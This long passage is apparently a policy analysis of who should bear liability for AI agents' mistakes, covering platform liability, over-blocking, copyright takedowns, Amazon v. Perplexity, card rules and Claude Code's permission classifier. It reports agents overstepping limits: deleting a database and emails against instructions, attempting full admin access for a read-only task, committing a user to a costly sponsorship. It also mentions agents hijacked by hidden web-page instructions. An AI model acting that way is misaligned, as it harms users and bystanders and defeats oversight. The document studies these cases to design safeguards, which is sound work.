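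In all these cases, users can't refuse a particular interaction. When people join a social network, for example, they accept whatever advertisements it shows them. On a marketplace, however, a buyer can decline to buy, and buyers who worry that a product is dangerous will pay less for it. Sellers then earn less and the platform can't charge them as much, so it has its own reason to keep dangerous goods out.

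Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary, and may even cause too much screening, if buyers bear all the harm, understand the risk and can see how hard the platform works to screen sellers. But if buyers can't see that work, a platform could cut it without losing sales, so liability helps even when buyers understand the risk perfectly. Liability also helps when a product harms people who never bought it, such as the neighbours of someone whose hoverboard battery starts a fire.

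A deployer who buys an agent and risks only their own files is in roughly the position of a marketplace buyer. The case for liability is stronger when the person harmed had no chance to decline the risk, like the stranger who lost her place in the gym queue. There is still a case when the deployer is harmed, because Shi and DiFranzo's survey of public documents suggests that deployers can rarely see how well a product checks its agents.

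Unlike the fraudulent advertiser in this model, which knows it is fraudulent, a deployer may have no idea that their agent is about to delete something. A higher price can't drive out deployers who cause harm if they are no different from the others until the accident happens. The company would have to rely on checking actions, and the model's analysis of price is less useful here.

The effect of platform liability also depends on whether the platform pays in addition to the firms or instead of them. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo 2023) models a marketplace that shares liability with its sellers, and finds that sellers invest less in safety when the platform takes on part of the liability. Making the platform pay can therefore leave consumers better or worse off. The gains are larger when the platform also screens out sellers who couldn't pay. Hua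 and Spier's model avoids much of the drop in safety investment because it holds the firms' own liability fixed and adds the platform's to it.

### When the check blocks too much

Suppose the company liable for $45,000 could buy a stricter filter at the same price of $0.50 per action. It would prevent 95% of losses instead of 80%, but it would also block 20% of harmless actions instead of 0.5%. Society should prefer the milder filter, because the extra protection is worth $0.75 per action while the extra blocked work costs deployers $3.90 per action.

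The company, however, expects to pay $4.50 per action without any check, so preventing another 15% of losses saves it $0.675. If it earns a $1 fee per action and loses only that fee when it blocks one, the extra blocking costs it $0.195, so it adopts the stricter filter. This is over-blocking, which means refusing harmless actions to avoid liability for harmful ones.

Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, identified this problem in strict liability for internet service providers. The cause resembles what Herbosch calls benefit externalization, because a provider pays for the harm while most of the benefit goes to its users. In April 2000, the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were sharing music through Napster on the university's network. Yale blocked Napster immediately afterwards. Some students may have been using it lawfully, but Yale bore very little of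 any loss to them.

Hua and Spier seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that a platform that sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake should face at least as much liability as one that doesn't, because the revenue it loses makes it reluctant to audit. Their result differs because their platform can charge a safe firm everything an interaction is worth to the firm, so the platform bears the whole loss when it blocks one. Hamdani's provider, like the company with the $1 fee, bears only a fraction of that loss.

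The danger therefore depends on how much the company loses by blocking good work. In the agent example, it would choose the milder check if each blocked action cost it more than about $3.46. It might well lose that much, since a customer whose agent refused one harmless action in five would probably cancel their subscription. Hamdani agrees that competition reduces over-blocking but doubts that competition eliminates it, because the company and its customers can't negotiate over every decision. He expects less over-blocking on auction sites, which earn a share of each sale, than at universities that give students free internet access.

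### Changing what the company owes

One remedy is to keep strict liability but reduce the amount owed. In the example, a company that owes between about $6,300 and $13,000 for each $50,000 loss will choose the milder check. If it owes less, it won't check at all, and if it owes more, it will choose the stricter filter. Hamdani warns that this works only if the company loses something each time it blocks an action. If it charges a flat monthly fee and no customers leave, blocking costs it nothing, so it will never choose the milder check. It will use the stricter filter if it owes enough to make checking worthwhile, and otherwise it won't check at all.

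Negligence avoids this difficulty because a court decides how much checking is enough. If the court accepts the milder check, a company that uses it isn't liable for the accidents the check misses, and switching to the stricter filter would only lose the company fees. But this works only if the court chooses the right standard. A judge who has just heard how an agent ruined a stranger may think the company should at least have used the stricter filter, and may not hear from the thousands of deployers whose harmless work that filter would have blocked.

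Partnoy objects that negligence is also expensive. Underwriters and other financial gatekeepers can often defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, which is called due diligence. They therefore spend money on work meant mainly to support that defence, and more on arguing in court about whether they did enough.

His alternative is a capped form of strict liability. A gatekeeper would pay a fixed percentage of whatever the company selling the shares pays in damages. It could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care, so a court would not need to examine its work. The gatekeeper and the company would negotiate the percentage and disclose it to investors, and the law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1% and 5%.

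That formula suits large companies that can pay damages, but it fails when the deployer can't. If the deployer pays only $5,000 of a $50,000 loss, a gatekeeper that agreed to cover 10% of the deployer's payment owes $500. The milder check would save the gatekeeper only $0.04 per action, so it won't run the check. The formula would work better as a percentage of the victim's loss. At 20%, the gatekeeper would owe $10,000, which is enough to make the check worthwhile but not enough to cause over-blocking.

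John Coffee proposed a different cap, based on a multiple of the most a gatekeeper had earned from the client in any recent year. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) compares the two plans and describes Coffee's as turning gatekeepers into insurers. An auditor may earn millions from one client, so a multiple of its fees is a serious threat. A customer who pays $20 a month for an agent brings in $240 a year, and even ten times that would not pay for the check in the example.

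The table shows what the company would do under each rule if it loses $1 per blocked action. In every row, the deployer pays the victim $5,000. The benefit to society is the harm prevented minus the cost of checking and of blocked work.

| What the company owes for a $50,000 loss | What it chooses | Benefit to society per action | What a victim receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $45,000, however careful it was | Stricter filter | $0.25 | $50,000 |
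| $10,000, however careful it was | Milder check | $3.40 | $15,000 |
| $45,000, but only if it skipped the milder check | Milder check | $3.40 | $5,000 |
| 10% of what the deployer pays | No check | $0 | $5,500 |

The rules that produce the best checking leave victims to bear most of their losses. Under full strict liability, a victim gets everything back, but deployers lose a fifth of their agents' harmless work. Separate insurance for victims could cover the uncompensated losses without changing how much the company checks, but someone would have to pay the premiums.

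The choice of rule also affects how many people use a service. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that strict liability and negligence can both lead a platform to take the right precautions. But when customers pay for the service and the victims are bystanders, more customers join under negligence. The platform doesn't pay for the harm that remains after reasonable precautions, so it doesn't add the cost of that harm to its price. With the milder check, each action still does an average of $1 of harm to strangers, so some of the extra use may not be worthwhile, as with the furniture shop's agent.

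### What happened with copyright notices

Under liability on notice, a company becomes liable if someone tells it about a wrong and it does nothing, but it doesn't have to look for wrongs itself. The best-known example is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright holder who finds an unlawful copy online can send a takedown request to the service that hosts or links to it. A service that promptly removes the material is safe from a copyright claim. The person who posted the material can object by sending a counter-notice.

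A notice can't stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds, but it could make a company fix a fault before the next accident. The forum thread of 13 April might have done this at Railway if the company had faced a penalty for ignoring it. But the rule also gives companies a reason to comply with any notice, because a search engine loses almost nothing by removing one link and could be sued for keeping an unlawful one.

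*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) provides the main evidence on how this works. Urban and her colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. They also drew random samples from more than 108 million takedown requests collected by a public archive over six months, and had law students examine each sampled request by hand. Most of the requests had gone to Google. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017) gives the sample sizes as 1,827 requests from the whole set and 1,732 about Google's image search.

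In the general sample, where every request appeared to come from automated software, nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4% of requests, the material the sender wanted removed did not match the copyrighted work at all, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole archive. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

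The image search requests came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70% of them raised serious questions. But one person sent 53% of the requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without her, the share falls to roughly 36%, which is still higher than for the automated requests.

A questionable request does harm only if the service complies with it. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. Even if every request it refused was questionable, it must have complied with about nine in ten of the questionable ones. Some of those removals were probably right, since a badly written request can still point to an unlawful copy.

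Google helped fund the study and had an interest in showing that copyright holders send bad notices. Urban and colleagues disclosed the funding and say that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. A post on a University of Akron blog accused them of using incomplete data to support dubious recommendations. They replied in 2017, and a list of research on over-removal from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes their reply as very persuasive. The data do come overwhelmingly from one company, and most of the services interviewed received few notices and still had people review them.

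The study also can't show how much of the over-removal the law caused, because it has no comparison with services that faced no liability. It does show that objections did little to correct mistakes. Services described the counter-notice procedure as impractical and said people seldom used it. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders made even more errors than software, but that automation had produced too many requests for anyone to review properly. AI agents could likewise take too many actions for people at a company to check properly.

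Mistakes with agents may be easier to notice, however. The owner of a web page may never learn that it has disappeared from Google's results, whereas a deployer will usually find out that an agent's order or payment didn't go through. If the deployer is a paying customer of the company that blocked the transaction, the company will probably hear about it too.

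## Tool providers as gatekeepers

A tool provider, the company whose service an agent acts on, has the last chance to stop a mistake. An agent can't delete a file at a cloud host or move money out of a bank unless that company's computers carry out the request. A check at that point works regardless of which model wrote the request or which product sent it, so one change at a bank can protect every account there from mistakes by any agent.

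But the tool provider usually knows little about what the agent is supposed to do. When the furniture shop's agent pays the fraudulent £18,000 invoice, the bank receives an account number and an amount, but not the email that misled the agent.

### What a tool provider can do

Many useful checks don't depend on knowing the purpose. The bank could give the shop's agent an access token that can read the balance and pay existing suppliers but can't add a new one. The bank's server checks each request only against the token's permissions and rejects anything they don't cover, so the agent can't get around the limits by giving a reason for its request. This works only if somebody chooses the right permissions in advance, which PocketOS failed to do.

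A provider can also make an action reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. A bank can similarly hold the first payment to a new account overnight.

PocketOS's founder wanted Railway to ask for confirmation through a separate channel, which puts a person back in the decision. The confirmation request has to go to a device the agent can't operate, such as the bookkeeper's phone. Email may not be separate enough, because an agent that can read the shop's email could click the confirmation link itself.

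Spending limits cap the damage without anyone having to judge individual payments. The least selective check is for the tool provider to refuse all agents. The table shows how each check would handle the fraudulent invoice and a genuine £18,000 invoice that the supplier sends twice by mistake.

| Check by the bank | Fraudulent invoice | Genuine invoice sent twice | Effect on good payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
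| Token limited to existing suppliers | Stops it | Misses it | Someone must add each new supplier by hand |
| Overnight wait for new accounts | Stops it if the bookkeeper notices | Misses it | New suppliers wait a day |
| Confirmation on the bookkeeper's phone | Stops it if she is suspicious | Stops it if she remembers paying | She has to answer every time |
| Limit of £2,000 a day | Stops it | Stops both copies | Blocks every large invoice |
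| No payments by agents | Stops it | Stops both copies | The shop pays by hand again |

Judging individual requests is much harder. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 at a cloud host is a mistake, and the host builds a detector that flags 90% of the mistakes and only 5% of the deliberate deletions. Out of 10,000 deletions, it will flag 9 of the 10 mistakes and about 500 of the deliberate ones. If the host refuses every flagged request, it will turn away about 55 deliberate deletions for each mistake it prevents. The detector is too inaccurate to justify that, but the host could use it to delay flagged deletions instead, since it would pay only for a little extra storage and almost nobody would mind.

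### Do interfaces control agents better than law controls people?

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl argue that interfaces already constrain AI agents more firmly than the law constrains human agents. An employer can tell a human buyer to spend no more than $500, but the buyer can ignore the instruction. The law relies on the buyer's fear of losing pay or being sued, which software doesn't have. But software needs an interface to act on another company's system, and that company decides which requests the interface will accept. If a program asks for too much, it gets an error message and the action doesn't go through.

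Their example is Marla, a historian who asks an agent to buy books about an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other's prices. (A book about flies really did reach that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent sends the order to the seller's interface, which requests payment from the card company's interface. The price is above Marla's credit limit, so the card company declines the payment and the agent reports that the purchase failed.

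Smaller mistakes may get through, but Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any purchase above $250. She can also dispute a charge and ask for a chargeback, in which the card company takes the money back from the seller. Desai and Riedl expect the market to help too, because sellers and banks can refuse to deal with a company whose agents cause too many returns and chargebacks.

Desai and Riedl are right about what a server can do, but its owner may not make it do those things. A credit limit stops the purchase of a $24 million book, but not of a $900 book for someone who wanted to spend $50. Railway's interface allowed an instant deletion because Railway had designed it that way. Desai and Riedl also write that mistaken purchases are in nobody's interest, which is a bit too optimistic, because a seller profits when a buyer doesn't bother to return an unwanted $15 item.

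They also assume that an agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation. But an agent that operates a web browser can use the pages the seller built for people, and the seller may not know it's there. Even where a seller provides an interface for agents, harmful requests can look ordinary. Desai and Riedl cite a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent ignored her instructions and deleted her emails, an action that an email service can hardly forbid because users need it.

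### How tool providers do on the five questions

Tool providers are well placed to stop an action, since nothing happens unless their servers act. They are much less able to foresee harm, though some have relevant information they don't use. Even without knowing the agent's task, a cloud host can tell whether a disk received new data a minute ago or has been idle for a year, and the busy one deserves more caution. A bank can likewise compare a payment with years of the customer's habits.

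A deployer can't easily bypass the bank that holds its money, but it can move to a cloud host with fewer checks, and an agent can pose as a person. Each provider also protects only its own service, so a task that involves ten services needs all ten providers to be careful.

Some checks are more disruptive than others. Delaying a deletion causes little disruption, but delaying anything urgent causes a lot. Refusals are the most disruptive, and they risk blocking legitimate actions.

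Providers also differ in what they gain by not checking. A cloud host gains little from a mistaken deletion. An online shop earns money even on mistaken sales, but has to handle the returns. A shop that also sells advertising has a reason unrelated to safety to refuse agents, since they don't look at advertisements the way people do.

Railway's quick correction is evidence about these private incentives. The fix took only days, so it was probably fairly cheap, but cost alone can't explain why Railway made it after Crane's widely read complaint and not after the less visible report on its own forum.

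Railway may have been about to make the change anyway, and other hosts may have fixed the same fault before anyone lost data, in which case nobody would have heard about it. But if Railway is typical, commercial pressure leads providers to fix faults faster when they have become embarrassing than when they have only been reported. Making providers liable for harm from faults they had been told about could speed up those repairs, perhaps with liability limited to faults they could fix cheaply.

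### Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's agent

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main court case about a tool provider's power to refuse agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how Perplexity's Assistant works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction for using the page. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser and repeats the process. Amazon's servers communicate with the user's browser throughout, never with Perplexity's servers.

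Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop in October and sued in November.

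Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a trial. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. In her view, a customer's permission to use the account was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

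### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. Because the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", and Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's, they concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

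The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, a shopper who used the Assistant might have been helping to commit a crime. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the court found this argument weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

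The court held only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling did not require Amazon to give agents access, and a footnote added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

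The result could also differ for other agents. Cooley notes that a company might itself "access" a website if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly. Many agents run on their maker's servers and work for hours without using the user's computer, so the ruling may not protect their makers.

Wilson Sonsini advises the makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. A company that follows this advice will send everything through the customer's browser, where an agent's request can look just like a click by the customer. Companies may therefore have a legal incentive to choose a design that makes it harder for tool providers to know when an agent is acting.

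The ruling could also make the deployer responsible. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may have a claim against the user for breaking its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, raises this possibility and worries that people would have to check whether they are allowed to visit each site. He also thinks courts may look more closely at how much a company helps its users, and treat the company as the one acting if it helps beyond some point that nobody has yet defined.

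Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns which computers communicated with Amazon's, it could undermine the basis of the August ruling.

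A platform can win on a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ Labs persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public information from LinkedIn was not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray recount.

### Protecting customers or shutting out rivals

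Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the day before it filed the new complaint. Users saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

Safety is a good reason to let a shop refuse agents like these. In its October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't give it lower spending limits or investigate a sudden wave of mistaken orders. It would also be unfair to make a company pay for what agents do on its site while forbidding it to turn any away.

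Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Desai and Riedl mention that the delivery company Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that included listing restaurants without permission, which led to late orders and complaints.

But Amazon also competes with the agents it wants to exclude. It has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that buys from other brands. Perplexity replied that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Some of Amazon's complaints concern sales more than safety. It objected that Comet doesn't let customers add products to existing deliveries, and that agents skip the personalised parts of its shopping pages. In January 2026, CNBC reported that Amazon's own AI shopping tool had angered retailers who didn't want it collecting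 information from their websites.

The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a joint brief that Amazon's legal theory would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, argued that users, rather than Perplexity, operate the Assistant.

Amazon seems to want more control than its safety concerns require. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse entirely, and its spokesperson defended a right to decide "whether or not to participate". A shop that cared only about safety would presumably admit a rival's agent once the agent identified itself and handled passwords properly. Amazon's concerns may still be valid, and an agent that hides its identity makes gatekeeping harder.

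### Senator Warner's bill

Congress could separate the two motives by letting a platform refuse an agent only for certain reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed this in the AI AGENT Act, which he published as a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its main provisions.

Large online platforms would have to let a user's chosen agent act "on the same terms as a user". Agents would use a separate interface instead of the user's browser. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. They would also have to keep records of what their agents do, protect users' data and put users' interests first. A platform could impose security conditions and cut off a malicious agent, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review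 them.

The separate interface would solve part of the problem Comet created, because the platform would know it was dealing with an agent. But the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Comet's does.

The bill also doesn't settle how the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider would split the cost of a mistake in a case like one Davis Wright Tremaine describes, where a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. If Congress adds a rule on this, it will have to account for the duty to admit agents, since a platform that can't refuse an agent has less control over the losses. In July, the bill was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the firm expected the text to change.

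### What payment cards show

Banks that issue payment cards have long worked under the kind of rule that tool providers might face. Under the Truth in Lending Act, an American cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and nothing for charges made after reporting the card lost or stolen. A bank that thinks the cardholder authorised a charge has to prove it. Debit cards have weaker protection, which shrinks if the customer is slow to report the problem.

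A bank that has to cover losses from stolen cards saves money by stopping thieves, and it's well placed to do so because it sees every purchase on the card. It can compare a new purchase with the customer's habits, and can decline it within seconds or text the customer to ask whether they made it. The incentive is weaker for online fraud, because banks can often pass that loss to the shop through a chargeback.

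The security researcher Ross Anderson offered some evidence for this effect in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily leave the customer with the loss. Anderson wrote that the British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, although American banks may have spent less on security. The two countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits the theory that those who bear the losses from fraud look harder for it.

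An agent's mistaken purchase fits badly into these rules. The law defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by a person other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Suppose an agent buys hiking boots when the user wanted running shoes. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different law, the cardholder made the purchase. If a court treats the agent like a human helper, the cardholder probably gave it some authority by sharing the card details. In either case, the cardholder has the boots, which may count as a benefit.

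In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate spent about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the $50 liability limit didn't apply because Martin had voluntarily let him use the card. The limit might also not protect a user who tells an agent to spend at most $500.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. Criminals can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them may buy gift cards and send the codes to the criminals. This looks much more like ordinary card fraud, because the cardholder gets no benefit and never dealt with the criminals. But the cardholder had given the card to the software that made the purchase.

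Congress could extend the $50 limit to agents' mistakes. Banks would then have a reason to look for these mistakes, but they would find them much harder to detect than theft. A thief's spending often differs from the customer's, whereas an agent that buys the wrong shoes may buy them from the customer's favourite shop at a normal price. Users would also have less reason to give careful instructions, and someone who regretted a purchase could blame the agent.

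British law already makes banks refund some transfers that the customer approved. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to refund up to £85,000 to consumers and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. But the rule covers only fraud, so it wouldn't help a shop whose agent paid an honest supplier twice.

### How an agent can prove it had permission

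New payment schemes try to record what the user allowed. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Its records are called mandates, and a user signs them with a cryptographic key, which makes later changes detectable. In the version Google first published, a purchase made while the user is away works roughly as follows:

1. The user asks an agent for black running shoes in size 9, for at most $120, by Friday.
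2. The agent repeats the request as it understands it. The user checks this and signs it, which creates an "intent mandate".
3. The agent finds a pair and presents the mandate to the shop. The shop can accept it or insist that the user return to approve the purchase.
4. The shop signs a description of the order and its price, so it can't quietly change them later.
5. The card network and the bank receive a "payment mandate" showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank then approves or declines the payment.

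If the user is present, they sign the final order as well, in a "cart mandate".

The protocol has no rule of its own for who bears a loss. The card network's rules and ordinary law determine who does, and the mandates serve as evidence. If the user signed an order for the wrong shoes, the record is evidence against them, and they will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the agent bought $300 boots under the $120 mandate, the record shows that it exceeded its permission. The user then has a much better argument than Martin, whose limit was only spoken. But the bank, the shop and the agent's provider may still argue over which of them should pay.

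Mandates could also reduce the tool provider's main weakness, its limited knowledge of what a request is for. A shop doesn't have to guess what the user wanted if it can compare the order with the size, colour and price the user signed. This works only for limits the user thought to include. A signed request for "good running shoes" authorises many pairs the user wouldn't want.

A cloud host could use the same approach. If a programmer signed a task that covered only the test environment, the host's server could reject a request to delete a live disk without any other information about the job.

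## Platform operators as gatekeepers

A platform operator can find out what the user wanted without a signed mandate, because the user typed the request into the operator's software. That software also receives and carries out every tool call the model writes, so the operator can compare each call with the request before it runs.

Anthropic operates the coding agent Claude Code and also develops the model behind it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example from the company's own offices. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. To the cloud host, this would have looked like a valid request from an authorised customer. Anthropic's software also had the original instruction, and an automatic check blocked the action because it didn't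 match that instruction.

The operator also decides what the agent may do without asking, and a change to the default settings can affect thousands of customers at once. But the operator sees only what passes through its own software, which is why Cursor couldn't tell what was on PocketOS's disk. An operator can get some of the missing information by looking it up before the agent acts. For example, Anthropic's check now looks up whether a repository is public before the agent sends code to it.

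### How a permission system works

In Claude Code's "auto mode", an action passes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to delete a folder.
2. The software compares the call with a list of rules. Some rules allow an action, some forbid it, and some require the user's approval.
3. If no rule settles the matter, a classifier examines the call. This is a separate automatic check that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.
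4. If the classifier blocks the call, the model has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.
5. If the classifier allows the call, the software runs it and returns the result to the model.

In the older manual mode, the user answers a prompt instead of leaving the decision to a classifier. An operator can also run commands in a sandbox, as Cursor does, and log every call, result and approval.

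Users can easily write allow rules that permit too much. A user who is tired of approving small Python programs might allow all Python commands, but a Python program can delete files, send data to strangers or do almost anything else. Auto mode therefore ignores allow rules this broad. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside website. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

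### How often people refuse

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

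To find out how well people review prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

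Using both the testers and the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose live database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments on automation bias, and the gap is too large for a moderate improvement in human attention to close. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt, and see no prompts in a quarter of sessions, prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands.

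Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval on. In that case, manual sessions would have a higher rate of serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

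An operator that prompts the user to approve or block an agent's action provides a much weaker check than the old human intermediary did. A bookkeeper who paid invoices herself was already thinking about the payment, but someone who has given the job to an agent is usually thinking about something else when the prompt appears.

People do push back on bigger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, though many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety. This suggests that operators should ask for approval rarely, and about decisions a person can understand. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

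How much harmless work the classifier stops also matters, but Anthropic's August figures don't include that. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block. Without knowing how many of those blocks were mistakes, we can't tell how much over-blocking comes with the 89%.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

To hold an operator liable, a court would need a way to decide whether the operator's checks were good enough. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a framework that starts with the relationship between the person's plan and the agent's actions. It has three categories, one with two versions. Yao uses "developer" for the company that builds the agent, which is usually the platform operator as defined here.

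| Interaction | Closest existing law | Who mainly pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use: a person directs each step | Product defects and warnings | The person, unless the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The company that built the agent, unless the person controlled or knowingly approved the means |
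| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and a person acts | A professional relying on a consultant | Depends on whether the product showed how uncertain its advice was |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for purposes of their own | The company that built the agent, however careful it was |

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship, though Heyneman hadn't approved it, was a means to the goal he had set. The main question is then whether the product gave him a real chance to refuse.

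Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a product has to do four things:

- describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect outsiders, involve significant money or have legal consequences;
- show its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice that people may rely on;
- check at intervals that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, especially when it is about to do something foreseeably risky;
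- keep records of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals any later tampering.

The last requirement deals with a conflict of interest, since the company that keeps the log may be the one the victim sues. If the log is missing or incomplete, Yao would let a court assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove that it wasn't at fault. In the PocketOS case, this rule would have given Cursor a strong reason to show whether an approval prompt had appeared.

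Software designers can build these features, and courts can check for them more easily than a jury can decide whether a model's output was reasonable. But a court should do more than check that a confirmation prompt exists. The testers in Anthropic's study had a prompt, and 86% of them approved the dangerous command. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts and calls for experiments on this.

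### An agent that works through the night

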